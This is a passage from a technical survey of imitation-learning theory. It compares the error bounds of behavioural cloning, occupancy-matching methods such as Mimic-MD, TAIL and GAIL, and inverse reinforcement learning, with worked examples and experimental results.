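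2. Consider only policies that copy the expert in every state that D₁ visits at the same step.
3. Use D₂ to estimate how often the expert is in each state-action pair at each step after having left the states of D₁ at least once.
4. Choose the policy whose own frequencies on such episodes are closest to these estimates in total absolute difference.

The learner and the expert act identically in the states of D₁, so episodes that stay within those states contribute nothing to the gap. Other episodes are rare because, by the argument for cloning, the expert enters a state outside D₁ at any given step with probability of order |S|/N. The probability that it does so at some point in the episode's H steps is therefore at most of order q = |S|H/N.

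The estimation error is smaller for rare events. The expected error for a state that the expert visits with probability p_s on these episodes is at most of order √(p_s/N), and the p_s sum to at most q. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the total error at one step by

√(|S|q/N) = √(|S| · (|S|H/N) / N) = |S|√H / N.

Over H steps, this gives a gap of order |S|H^1.5/N. If N is below |S|H, the bound on q exceeds 1, and using q ≤ 1 instead recovers H√(|S|/N). The full result is therefore

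V(π_E) − E[V(π)] ≲ min{H, H√(|S|/N), |S|H^1.5/N}.

Splitting the data keeps the estimates unbiased, because D₁ determines which states count as unrecorded and D₂ is independent of D₁. Maximum likelihood alone would not select this policy, because it does not specify which actions to take in unrecorded states.

The objective in step 4 is a polynomial of degree H in the policy's action probabilities, so computation was initially a concern. A follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), proves that a learner can optimise this objective efficiently. An approximate solution is also enough, since an optimisation error of ε adds only ε to the bound. For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues do not improve on the cloning rate, even with known dynamics.

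### Lower bounds with known dynamics

Knowing the dynamics does not help if actions do not affect the next state. If only the expert's action earns a reward, a learner in a state missing from the demonstrations has to guess, although a wrong guess loses only that step's reward. At each step, the expert can be in such a state with probability of order |S|/N, so the gap between the expert's and the learner's total reward over H steps can be of order |S|H/N. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order.

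The follow-up paper proves another lower bound, of order H^1.5/N, using problems with only three states and at least 6H demonstrations. A slightly larger problem shows where the extra √H comes from. At each step, the agent reaches a fork with probability 1/N and must permanently choose left or right. The expert's choice may differ from step to step. For about 37% of the steps, no demonstration contains a visit to the fork. The learner can use the other steps to estimate how many of these missing choices are left turns, but its estimate is typically off by a number of order √H. Each missing choice matters with probability 1/N and affects up to H in later reward, so the error in the learner's return is of order H^1.5/N. The true reward may favour either side, so an error in either direction can lower the learner's return. An expert that is optimal for the true reward would always turn towards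 the better side, and the paper finds that a learner can sometimes do better when it knows that the expert is optimal.

This lower bound has no factor of |S|, although Xu and colleagues (2021) quote it with one and conclude that Mimic-MD's rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound exceeds the larger of the two lower bounds by a factor of min{|S|, √H}, which is about 32 with 100 states and 1,000 steps.

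Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured that conventional matching cannot reach the rate of Mimic-MD, because it ignores that the expert's action is known in every recorded state. The 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues presents an adversarial algorithm, TAIL, as a counterexample. TAIL also splits the data in half. If the first half reveals all the expert's actions along a path, TAIL computes the probability of that path exactly from the known dynamics. It uses the second half only to estimate the contribution of the other paths. Matching this improved estimate requires on the order of |S|H^1.5/ε demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors.

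TAIL shows that the adversarial form of the problem is not an obstacle, but it does not refute the conjecture, which was about matching the raw frequencies d̂. TAIL replaces these frequencies with a better estimate. In the same paper's experiments, the number of demonstrations that older methods needed grew in line with their upper bounds, which fits the conjecture.

### Why one demonstration can be enough

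The offline lower bound uses a problem in which every mistake is permanent. This problem is the worst case for cloning but easy for a learner that matches occupancy measures and knows the dynamics. Xu and colleagues (2022) study a class of such problems, which they call RBAS MDPs, for "reachable bad absorbing states". In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and can lead to any good state. Every other action earns 0 and leads to a bad state. Bad states earn nothing, and the agent can never return from them to a good state. They modelled the class on tasks such as Hopper, where a wrong movement makes the robot fall and ends the episode.

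For every problem in this class, they prove that total variation matching has an expected gap of order

min{1, √(|S|/N)}.

The bound does not depend on the horizon. Even with one demonstration, the learner loses at most about one step's reward.

The smallest example has two good states, s¹ and s², one bad state b, and two steps. The episode starts in s¹ or s² with equal probability, and the expert's action leads to either good state with equal probability. The learner has two demonstrations that both start in s¹. One stays there and the other moves to s², so neither shows what to do in s² at step 1.

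A clone that picks an action at random in s² makes a mistake with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and then loses the whole return of 2, so its gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Now suppose that a matching learner takes the expert's action in the recorded states, and in s² at step 1 with probability β. Its distance from the data has two parts:

- **Step 1.** The learner is in each good state half the time, while the demonstrations are always in s¹. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for any β, because neither action in s² occurs in the data.
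- **Step 2.** The learner is in each good state with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in b with probability 0.5(1 − β). The data have 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The distance is 0.5(1 − β) for the good states and 0.5(1 − β) for the bad state, or 1 − β in total.

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. The learner therefore takes the expert's action in s², even though the demonstrations don't show what the expert does there, and its gap is zero. The data at step 2 determine the action at step 1, because any other action leads to a state that never appears in the demonstrations. Cloning's objective is a sum of separate terms for each state and step, so the data at one step don't affect the action it chooses at another.

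The general proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the learner follows the expert from step h + 1 up to the second-to-last step, and consider its choice at step h. The expert's action is always one of the best choices for the matching distance at step h, though other actions may tie with it, and it is the only best choice for the later distances. Taking it more often moves some probability from bad states to good ones. Each unit moved lowers the distance on the bad states by one unit. It raises the distance on the good states by less than one unit because, as long as some probability remains in bad states, the learner visits at least one good state less often than the demonstrations do, and the expert's action can reach that state. The total distance therefore falls, so the learner must copy the expert in every good state, including those missing from the demonstrations.

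The argument fails at the last step because no data come after it. If the learner in the example has only the demonstration that stays in s¹, it still acts correctly at step 1. At step 2, it is in s² with probability 0.5. Every action there gives the same distance, so the learner can lose up to 0.5. In general, the whole gap comes from this last step, where the estimation argument gives a bound of √(|S|/N) and the reward caps the loss at 1.

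### Experiments with few demonstrations

Xu and colleagues (2022) tested total variation matching on Hopper and on a tabular problem with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. The table shows the average imitation gap with episodes of 1,000 steps. A negative gap means the learner outperformed the expert.

| Demonstrations | Cloning, tabular | Matching, tabular | Cloning, Hopper | Matching, Hopper |
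|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998.9 | 0.71 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 4 | 998.6 | 0.64 | 2,885 | 6 |
| 7 | 998.1 | 0.61 | 2,225 | −16 |
| 10 | 997.6 | 0.55 | 1,397 | 7 |

In further experiments with one demonstration, the horizon ranged from 100 to 2,000 steps. The matching learner's gap stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 on the tabular problem and between −32 and 33 on Hopper. The gap for cloning on Hopper rose from 3 to 6,241.

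The estimation-based proof cannot explain these results. On the tabular problem with one demonstration and 1,000 steps, the estimation error is 1,895, which exceeds the largest possible gap. The learner is still close to the expert because it does not need an accurate estimate of how often the expert visits each good state.

The tabular comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage, however, because the clone learns a separate policy for each step. With one demonstration, it has to guess in 18 of the 19 good states at every step, so it errs with probability 0.47 per step and earns about 1.1 in total, which agrees with the measured gap. If the expert's action is the same at every step, as in the basic version of the model, a clone that pooled all 1,000 steps would almost certainly have data on every good state and copy the expert perfectly. The Hopper results are better evidence for matching,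 because Hopper's state is continuous and pooling doesn't remove the difficulty.

The theorem also covers learners that do not reach the exact minimum. If the total distance is within ε of the smallest possible value, the gap grows by a term of order ε/c, where c is the smallest probability that the learner, after taking an expert action in one good state, reaches a particular good state at a later step. This probability is at most one divided by the number of good states, so problems with many good states require more accurate optimisation. In the tabular experiments with one demonstration, ε/c was about 0.44. The theorem multiplies this term by 8, and its bound was about 4.5 (ignoring a further constant), while the measured gap was 0.71.

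The main restriction is that the proof assumes any departure from the expert leads to a bad state. In such a problem, a learner can find the expert's action just by avoiding states the expert never visits. The proof also covers problems with several safe actions per state if the reward depends only on the state. It does not cover a robot that can stay upright in many ways and earns more by moving faster, which is closer to the real Hopper task. It also does not explain the strong HalfCheetah policy that AdRIL learned from few demonstrations, because episodes on that task do not end in a fall.

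### When matching gains nothing from later steps

Xu and colleagues (2022) also describe a class of problems in which total variation matching does as badly as the general bound allows. Only the expert's action earns a reward of 1, and every state is absorbing, so the agent stays where it starts whatever it does. Each problem therefore splits into H separate matching problems.

Suppose the starting state is s¹ or s² with probability 0.5 each, and 4 of 10 demonstrations start in s¹ and 6 in s². The expert's policy is at distance 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the data. A policy that takes the expert's action in s¹ with probability 0.8 matches the recorded frequency of 0.4, but it puts 0.1 on an action that the expert never takes. Its distance is also 0.2, yet it loses 0.1 at each step, even though the demonstrations show the correct action in both states.

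The loss of the worst tied policy is exactly half the total estimation error. If the learner chooses uniformly at random among the tied policies, the gap is of order min{H, H√(|S|/N)} for some problem in the class. This matches the upper bound and confirms the conjecture of Rajaraman and colleagues for this version of matching. Li and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies only to this algorithm. Cloning makes no mistakes in the two-state example. Across the whole class, it loses reward only in states missing from the demonstrations, so its gap is at most of order |S|H/N.

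Xu and colleagues (2022) expect adversarial methods to have similar properties, but other distance measures behave differently here. In the two-state example, minimising the Euclidean distance gives a unique probability of 0.9 for the expert's action in s¹ and a loss of 0.05 per step, so feature matching can go wrong even when there are no ties to break. GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence has a unique minimum at 1, the correct value. Its ideal discriminator gives the highest possible cost to any action missing from the data and a lower cost to the recorded one, so moving probability to the recorded action always helps. For problems in this class, an exact minimiser of GAIL's objective without the entropy bonus can go wrong only in unrecorded states, as with behavioural cloning. TAIL avoids the error by replacing the frequencies 0.4 and 0.6 with the true values of 0.5 once the first half of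 its data contains both states.

### The bounds in numbers

The table evaluates the bounds for 100 states and 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible gap is 1,000.

| Result | Order of the gap | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, and the offline lower bound | min{H, \|S\|H²/N} | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total variation matching, any problem | min{H, H√(\|S\|/N)} | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
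| Mimic-MD | min{H, H√(\|S\|/N), \|S\|H^1.5/N} | 1,000 | 100 | 3.2 |
| Total variation matching, bad absorbing states | min{1, √(\|S\|/N)} | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Lower bound, known dynamics | min{H, \|S\|H/N} | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Lower bound, known dynamics, N ≥ 6H | H^1.5/N | does not apply | 3.2 | 0.03 |

An upper bound of 1,000 or more is vacuous. At N = 100, every upper bound is vacuous except the one for bad absorbing states. The lower bound of |S|H/N implies that, up to constants, no method can guarantee anything better for all problems at that sample size. At N = 10,000, the cloning bound is still vacuous, while the plain matching bound is a tenth of the return. Mimic-MD improves on plain matching only once N exceeds |S|H, which is 100,000 demonstrations here.

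The bound for plain matching scales as 1/ε² and the bound for cloning as 1/ε, but plain matching requires more demonstrations only for gaps below 1. For a gap of 10, or 1% of the largest return, the bounds require about 10 million demonstrations with cloning, 1 million with plain matching and 316,000 with Mimic-MD. Cloning's bound falls below plain matching's once N exceeds |S|H², or 100 million demonstrations, where both bounds equal 1. For problems with bad absorbing states, this happens only after N reaches |S|H⁴, or 10¹⁴ demonstrations. Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a small change to the matching method that improves its rate on those problems to |S|/N, which is below the cloning bound at every sample size.

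## When adversarial training improves on behavioural cloning

In the comparisons so far, matching methods had the advantage over cloning when the horizon was long and the target gap large, but this relied on a bound for cloning that grows as H². Foster and colleagues show that the bound is too pessimistic for a clone that shares its parameters across steps, as a single neural network does. The gap of such a clone can grow only linearly with H, without any interaction with the environment. Any advantage of adversarial training over such a clone must therefore come from something else, such as a policy class that does not contain the expert.

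### Cloning as estimation of whole trajectories

The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises the sum of log π_h(a | s) also maximises the likelihood of the N recorded trajectories. Maximum-likelihood cloning therefore estimates the expert's distribution over whole trajectories without modelling the environment.

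Foster and colleagues measure the error of this estimate with the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², over all trajectories τ,

which lies between 0 and 2. Let P_E and P_π be the trajectory distributions of the expert and the clone, and let Π be a finite policy class that contains the expert. Standard theory for maximum likelihood then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

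D²(P_E, P_π) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N.

The horizon does not appear, because each trajectory counts as one observation.

For a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the imitation gap is at most 4H · D²(P_E, P_π). The proof uses the probability q that the two policies disagree at least once during an episode:

1. Episodes without a disagreement contribute nothing to the gap, and any other episode costs at most H, so the gap is at most Hq.
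2. It does not matter whether the expert or the learner controls the episode when measuring q, because both produce the same trajectories up to the first disagreement. An error measured on the expert's data therefore also holds for the learner's own episodes.
3. The squared Hellinger distance is at least q/4.

In the car example, an expert that always steers produces a single trajectory. The learner reproduces it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so q is 0.488 and D² is 2 − 2√0.512 = 0.569. The actual gap of 0.46 is below both Hq = 1.46 and 4H · D² = 6.83.

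The classical argument includes an unnecessary factor of H. It bounds the average disagreement per step, α, by a multiple of log|Π|/N, and then multiplies by H². But q, the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode, is at most Hα, and the data bound q directly at the rate log|Π|/N. If every policy in the class is deterministic, maximising the likelihood and minimising the number of disagreements select the same policies, those that agree with every recorded action, so the improvement comes entirely from the analysis.

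### Why the tabular bound is still quadratic

Together, the two results bound the gap by

8H log(2|Π|/δ) / N.

This bound is linear in H only if log|Π| does not grow with H. A tabular problem has |A|^|S| deterministic policies that use the same mapping from states to actions at every step, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|. If the mapping can change from step to step, as in the previous section, log|Π| is H times larger and the bound is quadratic in H again, in line with the tabular rate of |S|H²/N.

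With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 steps, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 114 for a shared policy, or 11% of the largest possible return. For separate policies it is about 111,000, which exceeds the largest possible return and so guarantees nothing.

When the expert's policy is the same at every step, behavioural cloning has a smaller bound than Mimic-MD for long horizons, even though Mimic-MD is given the dynamics. Cloning's bound is of order |S|H log|A|/N, while Mimic-MD's is of order |S|H^1.5/N.

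Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, rescaling returns so that the expert's was 1. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the gap to the expert's return stayed roughly constant on Walker2d. It fell slightly on Beamrider. On a bracket-completion task, the gap grew with the horizon, but so did a measure of the complexity of the expert's network, as the theory would suggest.

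In the earlier experiments, by contrast, behavioural cloning on Walker2d got much worse as the discount factor rose. Those experiments used demonstrations of a fixed length, whereas Foster and colleagues used longer demonstrations for longer horizons, and therefore had more data.

### Lower bounds that also apply to GAIL

No algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order H/N for deterministic experts, even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. To see why, suppose an episode starts in a rare state with probability 1/N and stays there whatever the agent does. As in the earlier lower bounds, the demonstrations miss this state with probability about 0.37, and the learner must then guess. A wrong guess loses a reward of 1 at each of the H steps, so the expected loss is about 0.5 × 0.37 × H/N.

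The theorem of Foster and colleagues fixes the environment before the algorithm is chosen, so the algorithm can have the dynamics built in and simulate unlimited episodes. The lower bound therefore covers GAIL's protocol, as well as learners that query the expert. With |S| − 1 rare starting states instead of one, the loss is of order |S|H/N. For tabular experts that act the same way at every step, interaction can then improve cloning's worst-case guarantee by at most a factor of order log|A|.

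Interaction can still help on particular problems. Foster and colleagues give an example with a state that the expert never visits, but where the expert's action would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that goes to this state and queries the expert needs only a few episodes, while cloning and DAgger still have a gap of order H/N. GAIL cannot exploit this state because it cannot query the expert.

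Stochastic experts are harder to imitate. Let σ² be the expected sum, over an episode, of the squared differences between the value of the expert's chosen action and the average value of its actions in that state. Up to constants, the gap of the clone is then at most

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / N) + H log N · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. In general, σ² can be as large as H², in which case reaching a gap of ε requires on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations. If no single action raises or lowers the expert's expected return by more than u, σ² is at most u²H, and the number of demonstrations required grows linearly with H for small ε.

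The first term is unavoidable. For any σ² between H and H², there is a problem on which every algorithm has a gap of order √(σ²/N) with probability at least 1/8. For example, an expert's first action might lead, with nearly even odds, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step or to one that gives no reward. N demonstrations determine the odds only to within about 1/√N, and an error of that size can reduce the expected return by about H/√N. Running more episodes doesn't help, because they contain no information about the expert's odds.

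### When the adversarial game is maximum likelihood

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that one version of the adversarial game is itself a form of maximum-likelihood cloning. The game is

min over r in R, max over π of V_r(π) − V̂_r(π_E) + λ · Ent(π),

where V̂_r(π_E) is the average return of the demonstrations under r. This is inverse reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight λ > 0, written with rewards instead of costs. Each reward r has a unique soft-optimal policy π_r, which maximises return plus entropy. Another way to choose a reward is by cloning: pick the r whose π_r gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood.

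To compare the two objectives, let Q_h and V_h be the soft-optimal values for r, including the entropy bonus. The soft-optimal policy satisfies λ log π_r(a | s) = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s), and Q_h is the immediate reward plus the expected next value. Therefore

−λ log π_r(a_h | s_h) = V_h(s_h) − r_h(s_h, a_h) − E[V_{h+1} | s_h, a_h].

Adding this up over an episode cancels most of the values and leaves the return decomposition:

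−λ Σ log π_r(a_h | s_h) = J(r) − Σ r_h(s_h, a_h) + Σ ℓ_h.

J(r) is the optimal value of the entropy-regularised problem, averaged over starting states. The term ℓ_h = V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − E[V_{h+1} | s_h, a_h] measures the luck of a transition, and V_1(s_1) − J(r) likewise measures the luck of the starting state.

The left side is the cloning loss times λ, and the first two terms on the right are the loss of the min-max game. The luck terms average to zero, so the two objectives are equal at the population level, up to the factor λ. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, every luck term is zero and the same holds on any finite dataset.

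In a deterministic environment, this game is therefore behavioural cloning over the class of soft-optimal policies for rewards in R. Its advantage over ordinary cloning can only come from this class, which may be much smaller than one designed without knowledge of the dynamics.

The equivalence also holds in reverse. Cloning over any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is the same as the min-max game with rewards of the form λ log π(a | s). All soft-optimal values are zero for these rewards, so there are no luck terms even if the environment is random.

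For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, the paper proves that the excess KL divergence between trajectory distributions falls as 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave a rate of 1/√N. Sampling error enters the loss only through the average features of the demonstrations, where it is of order 1/√N. Because the loss is curved around its minimum, the resulting error in the learned weights is also of order 1/√N. The excess loss is at most the product of these two errors, so it is of order 1/N.

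If the environment is deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert, the KL divergence is of order d/N for large enough N, up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound applies to the error in the reward weights.

Behavioural cloning has the same d/N rate when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation. Which method needs fewer demonstrations therefore depends on whether the expert's reward or policy is simpler to describe. A simple reward can lead to a complicated policy, and some simple policies can't be explained by any simple reward.

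These theorems describe an idealised version of GAIL's protocol, in which the learner has unlimited interaction and can solve the reinforcement learning problem exactly for every reward. They also apply to linear rewards and a positive entropy weight, whereas GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on most tasks.

### When transitions are random

When transitions are random, the min-max game can fit the learner's policy to lucky outcomes in the demonstrations rather than to the expert's choices. Suppose an expert robot jumps with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits, and each jump succeeds with probability 0.5. The reward class contains only multiples of a reward for success. In ten demonstrations, the robot jumps eight times and succeeds five times, one more than expected.

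Cloning sets the probability of a jump to 0.8, whether it optimises over all policies or only the soft-optimal ones. The min-max game trains the learner to match the success rate of 0.5, which it can reach only by always jumping. The game therefore raises the reward for success as high as the reward class allows.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quantifies this effect with an effective dimension. When transitions are deterministic and the class explains the expert, this dimension equals λd. Random transitions increase it. In the jumping example, it is 6λ for a single feature. A direct calculation confirms the factor of six. The game in effect estimates the probability of a jump as twice the success rate, which has variance 4 × 0.4 × 0.6/N = 0.96/N. The observed jump frequency has variance 0.8 × 0.2/N = 0.16/N.

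Maximum likelihood over soft-optimal policies uses the data better here, but its objective is generally not convex when transitions are random, whereas the min-max objective remains convex. It is not known whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this setting, even for tabular problems.

### Policies that cannot copy the expert

The results of Foster and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the expert, which is often false in robotics. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car that cannot recognise hand gestures at a junction and a humanoid robot whose body cannot reproduce a person's movements. The learner then has to make some mistakes, and it needs interaction to find out which ones are serious.

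A variant of the earlier path example shows why. The expert earns 1 at every step, and the learner has only two policies to choose from. At each step, the first policy takes the expert's action with probability 0.99 and otherwise falls off the path permanently, earning nothing more. The second takes the expert's action with probability 0.9 and otherwise stumbles, losing only that step's reward.

| Horizon | Loss of the policy that falls | Loss of the policy that stumbles |
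|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 100 |

Cloning selects the first policy at every horizon because that policy gives the recorded actions a higher probability. The demonstrations contain no falls or stumbles, so no amount of expert data would reveal the difference. A learner picks the better policy in each row if it runs both and compares their occupancy measures with the expert's. Here the total variation distance, summed over the steps, equals the loss. The example fits GAIL's protocol because the learner needs only demonstrations and its own episodes.

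If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε₀ of the expert's states, cloning by minimising disagreements can leave a gap of order H²ε₀ even with unlimited data. Foster and colleagues prove a bound linear in H for log-loss cloning, but they assume that some policy in the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence between whole trajectories, which is a much stronger condition than a small ε₀.

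In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study log-loss cloning under misspecification, with language models as a main application. The cloned policy's error can be of order H times that of the best available policy. They conclude that, in the worst case, a substantially better algorithm is unlikely to be computationally efficient.

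An upper bound in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the factor of H comes from a log B term. The bound multiplies the squared Hellinger distance of the best policy by 4(2 + log B), where B is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and that policy give to a trajectory. This ratio is a product of H per-step ratios, so log B can grow in proportion to H.

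Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive algorithms can avoid this barrier, so their result neither establishes nor rules out an advantage for GAIL.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a positive result for a learner that knows the dynamics. Their algorithm, STILE, chooses from a finite policy class Π that need not contain the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ, its gap is at most

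(3/(1−γ)) · min over π in Π of ‖d^π − d^E‖ + Õ( (1/(1−γ)) · √((log|Π| + log(1/δ)) / N) ),

where d^π and d^E are the occupancy measures of π and the expert, ‖·‖ is again the sum of absolute differences, and Õ hides logarithmic factors.

STILE uses a Scheffé tournament, a standard method for choosing among candidate distributions. For each pair of policies, the test function is 1 on the state-action pairs that the first policy visits more often than the second, and 0 elsewhere. The method keeps the policy whose averages of these functions are closest to the expert's. There are fewer than |Π|² test functions, so a moderate number of demonstrations is enough to estimate all of the expert's averages well. The tournament therefore avoids the failure of the unrestricted discriminator, and its test functions still distinguish any two candidates.

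In the path example with 1,000 steps, the stumbling policy is at distance 0.2 from the expert. Replacing 1/(1−γ) with 1,000 makes the first term of the bound 600, which is small enough to exclude the policy that falls. If every policy in the class fell with probability 0.01 per step, the smallest distance would be about 1.8 and the bound would be vacuous.

STILE requires known dynamics and compares all policies in the class, so it is more a statistical benchmark than a practical method. Under GAIL's protocol, the learner would instead have to estimate each policy's occupancy measure from its own episodes.

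Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose a more practical algorithm. It updates a reward against the learner's past policies, then trains the next policy in episodes that start from states in the demonstrations instead of the usual starting states. This avoids much of the search through long action sequences, but it requires a simulator that can start an episode from any recorded state, which GAIL's protocol does not provide.

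Under misspecification, starting from expert states can fail because the learner may be unable to reach those states. For example, a humanoid may learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get to that point. The paper proves that additional starting states help if they cover the states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. These can come from suboptimal robot demonstrations or other recordings.

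### Continuous actions

Cloning's guarantee also weakens when actions are real numbers. For an infinite policy class, the guarantee requires a finite set of representatives that closely approximate the probabilities every policy gives to trajectories. Deterministic policies with continuous actions generally have no such set, because two policies that differ only slightly may never produce the same trajectory, as with the steering angles in the discussion of divergences. Their squared Hellinger distance is then 2, the maximum.

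Small errors can also grow along the trajectory. Suppose a deviation from the expert's path doubles at each step, and the cloned policy adds an error of 0.001 each time without correcting earlier ones. The deviation is about 1 after 10 steps and about 1,000 after 20.

Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 that such exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for a broad group of offline methods. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes these as methods that ignore the dynamics and return policies that vary smoothly with the current state and whose randomness does not depend on it. An example is a Gaussian policy with a smooth mean and a fixed spread. The theorem does not cover offline methods that return other kinds of policy.

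The same paper proves a bound for min-max inverse reinforcement learning that does not require similar trajectory distributions. If the true reward belongs to the class R, the gap is at most

λ · Δ + 2 · max over r in R of |V̂_r(π_E) − V_r(π_E)|,

where Δ is the largest difference in entropy between any two policies. The second term depends only on how well the demonstrations estimate the expert's return under each reward. For linear rewards it is of order 1/√N, with constants that depend on the size of the features summed over an episode. Exponential compounding cannot occur, because a policy whose errors grew that way would have a much lower return under some reward in the class.

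This is the clearest separation between the two approaches, but it compares offline cloning with exact minimisation under known dynamics. In GAIL's protocol, the learner must also estimate its own returns from episodes and find a good policy, and both steps add error. The separation also requires the true reward to lie in the discriminator's class. The worst case does not describe every continuous task. On Walker2d, which has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found that cloning's rescaled gap did not grow with the horizon.

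### Experts whose values are simpler than their policies

An expert can be hard to copy because of choices that don't affect its performance. If two actions are equally good in each of |S| states, an optimal deterministic expert could follow any of 2^|S| policies, all with the same value function. Behavioural cloning has to learn which action the expert chose in each state, even though a learner given the values could take either one.

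Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that have a class of value functions containing the expert's action values, but no policy class known to contain the expert. Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step at a time:

1. At step h, it runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches.
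2. It finds the value function in the class under which the expert's actions most outperform the current policy's, then raises the probability of actions with high values. It repeats this many times.
3. It averages the resulting policies, keeps the average as the policy for step h, and moves on to step h + 1.

This order keeps the states at step h fixed during training, since they depend only on earlier steps. For returns of at most 1 and a class 𝒬 of value functions, OVI needs on the order of H⁵ log|A| log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴ expert queries, up to logarithmic factors. If 𝒬 is convex, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε². The bound grows faster with the horizon than cloning's, but it does not include the size of the policy class.

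OVI queries the expert in states the learner visits, which GAIL cannot do. Like DAgger, OVI is an on-policy value-matching method, so its guarantee is not evidence for GAIL.

In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64 units. Offline methods received 10 demonstrations and interactive methods 10 rounds of expert labels, with 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks with 64 units per layer, but their returns fell as the networks shrank. OVI performed well even with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline value-based method, generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

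The results suggest that querying the expert and learning values work better together than either does alone. They are a less direct test of the theorem, because the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, and network width is only a proxy for what a learner can represent. The comparison did not include GAIL.

Viano and colleagues also prove that offline data cannot replace the queries. They construct two-step problems, with only two candidate value functions, where every offline learner needs on the order of |S|/ε demonstrations.

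Even unlimited data can be insufficient for offline learners that derive their policy directly from values, as most value-based methods do. Such a learner must treat equally valuable actions alike, while the expert may always take the same one. In one three-state problem, this leads the learner to a state missing from the demonstrations with constant probability, and its gap is at least 1/4 for any dataset size. A GAIL learner could detect that it visits a state the expert never does and change its first action. The offline lower bounds and OVI's guarantee do not determine how well a learner with interaction but no queries can do in general.

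Another theorem is closer to GAIL because it concerns learners that have a class of rewards. Even if the learner knows the true reward function exactly and can query the expert along its own trajectories, it can need on the order of |S|/ε episodes in a problem with two steps. From the reward, it knows which states are good at the second step, but not which actions lead to them. GAIL has the same problem, although the theorem does not formally cover its mix of demonstrations and unlabelled episodes. It must learn the dynamics from these demonstrations and episodes, each of which shows the effect of only one action in one starting state.

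## Learning with unknown dynamics: exploration and interaction cost

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate them from data, so it needs to run K episodes in addition to using the N demonstrations. Most guarantees for this setting have one part that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks as K grows.

### Why an imitator has to explore

In the earlier example with a bad absorbing state, a learner that knew the dynamics could work out the expert's missing action in s² because the other action led to a state that never appears in the demonstrations. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics has to try both actions in s² to see where they lead. With unlimited demonstrations it could skip this step, because cloning would give it the expert's action in every state the expert visits.

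Early methods estimated the dynamics from the demonstrations, which requires many more of them. Xu and colleagues (2021) put the extra requirement at H⁸|S|³|A|/ε⁵ demonstrations for feature matching and H⁶|S|³|A|/ε³ for Syed and Schapire's game. Abbeel and Ng (2005), as discussed in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021), argued that an apprentice need not explore on purpose. Their argument applies to a learner that observes the true costs and has on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations, enough to model the environment wherever the expert is likely to go.

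With fewer demonstrations, random trial and error can fail badly. Suppose some episodes start in a side room that no demonstration shows. To reach the demonstrated corridor, the robot must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and any mistake ends the episode. Until it gets there, nothing it does resembles the expert, so the discriminator's reward doesn't guide it. Random choices succeed in about one in a million of these episodes. A learner that treats every untried action as if it led to the corridor tries at least one new action per episode until it gets there. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are only 40 to try, so it reaches the corridor within 40 such episodes.

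Theorists call this principle optimism. An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair, or subtracts it from the estimated cost. The bonus typically shrinks as 1/√n after n visits to the pair, so it steers the policy toward rarely visited pairs and has less effect as visits accumulate.

Shani and colleagues ran their algorithm on a tabular problem with and without the bonuses, averaging over 400 random seeds. The total shortfall against the expert during training was consistently lower with the bonuses, even when the learner started from a transition model estimated from the demonstrations.

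### Separating the two errors in online apprenticeship learning

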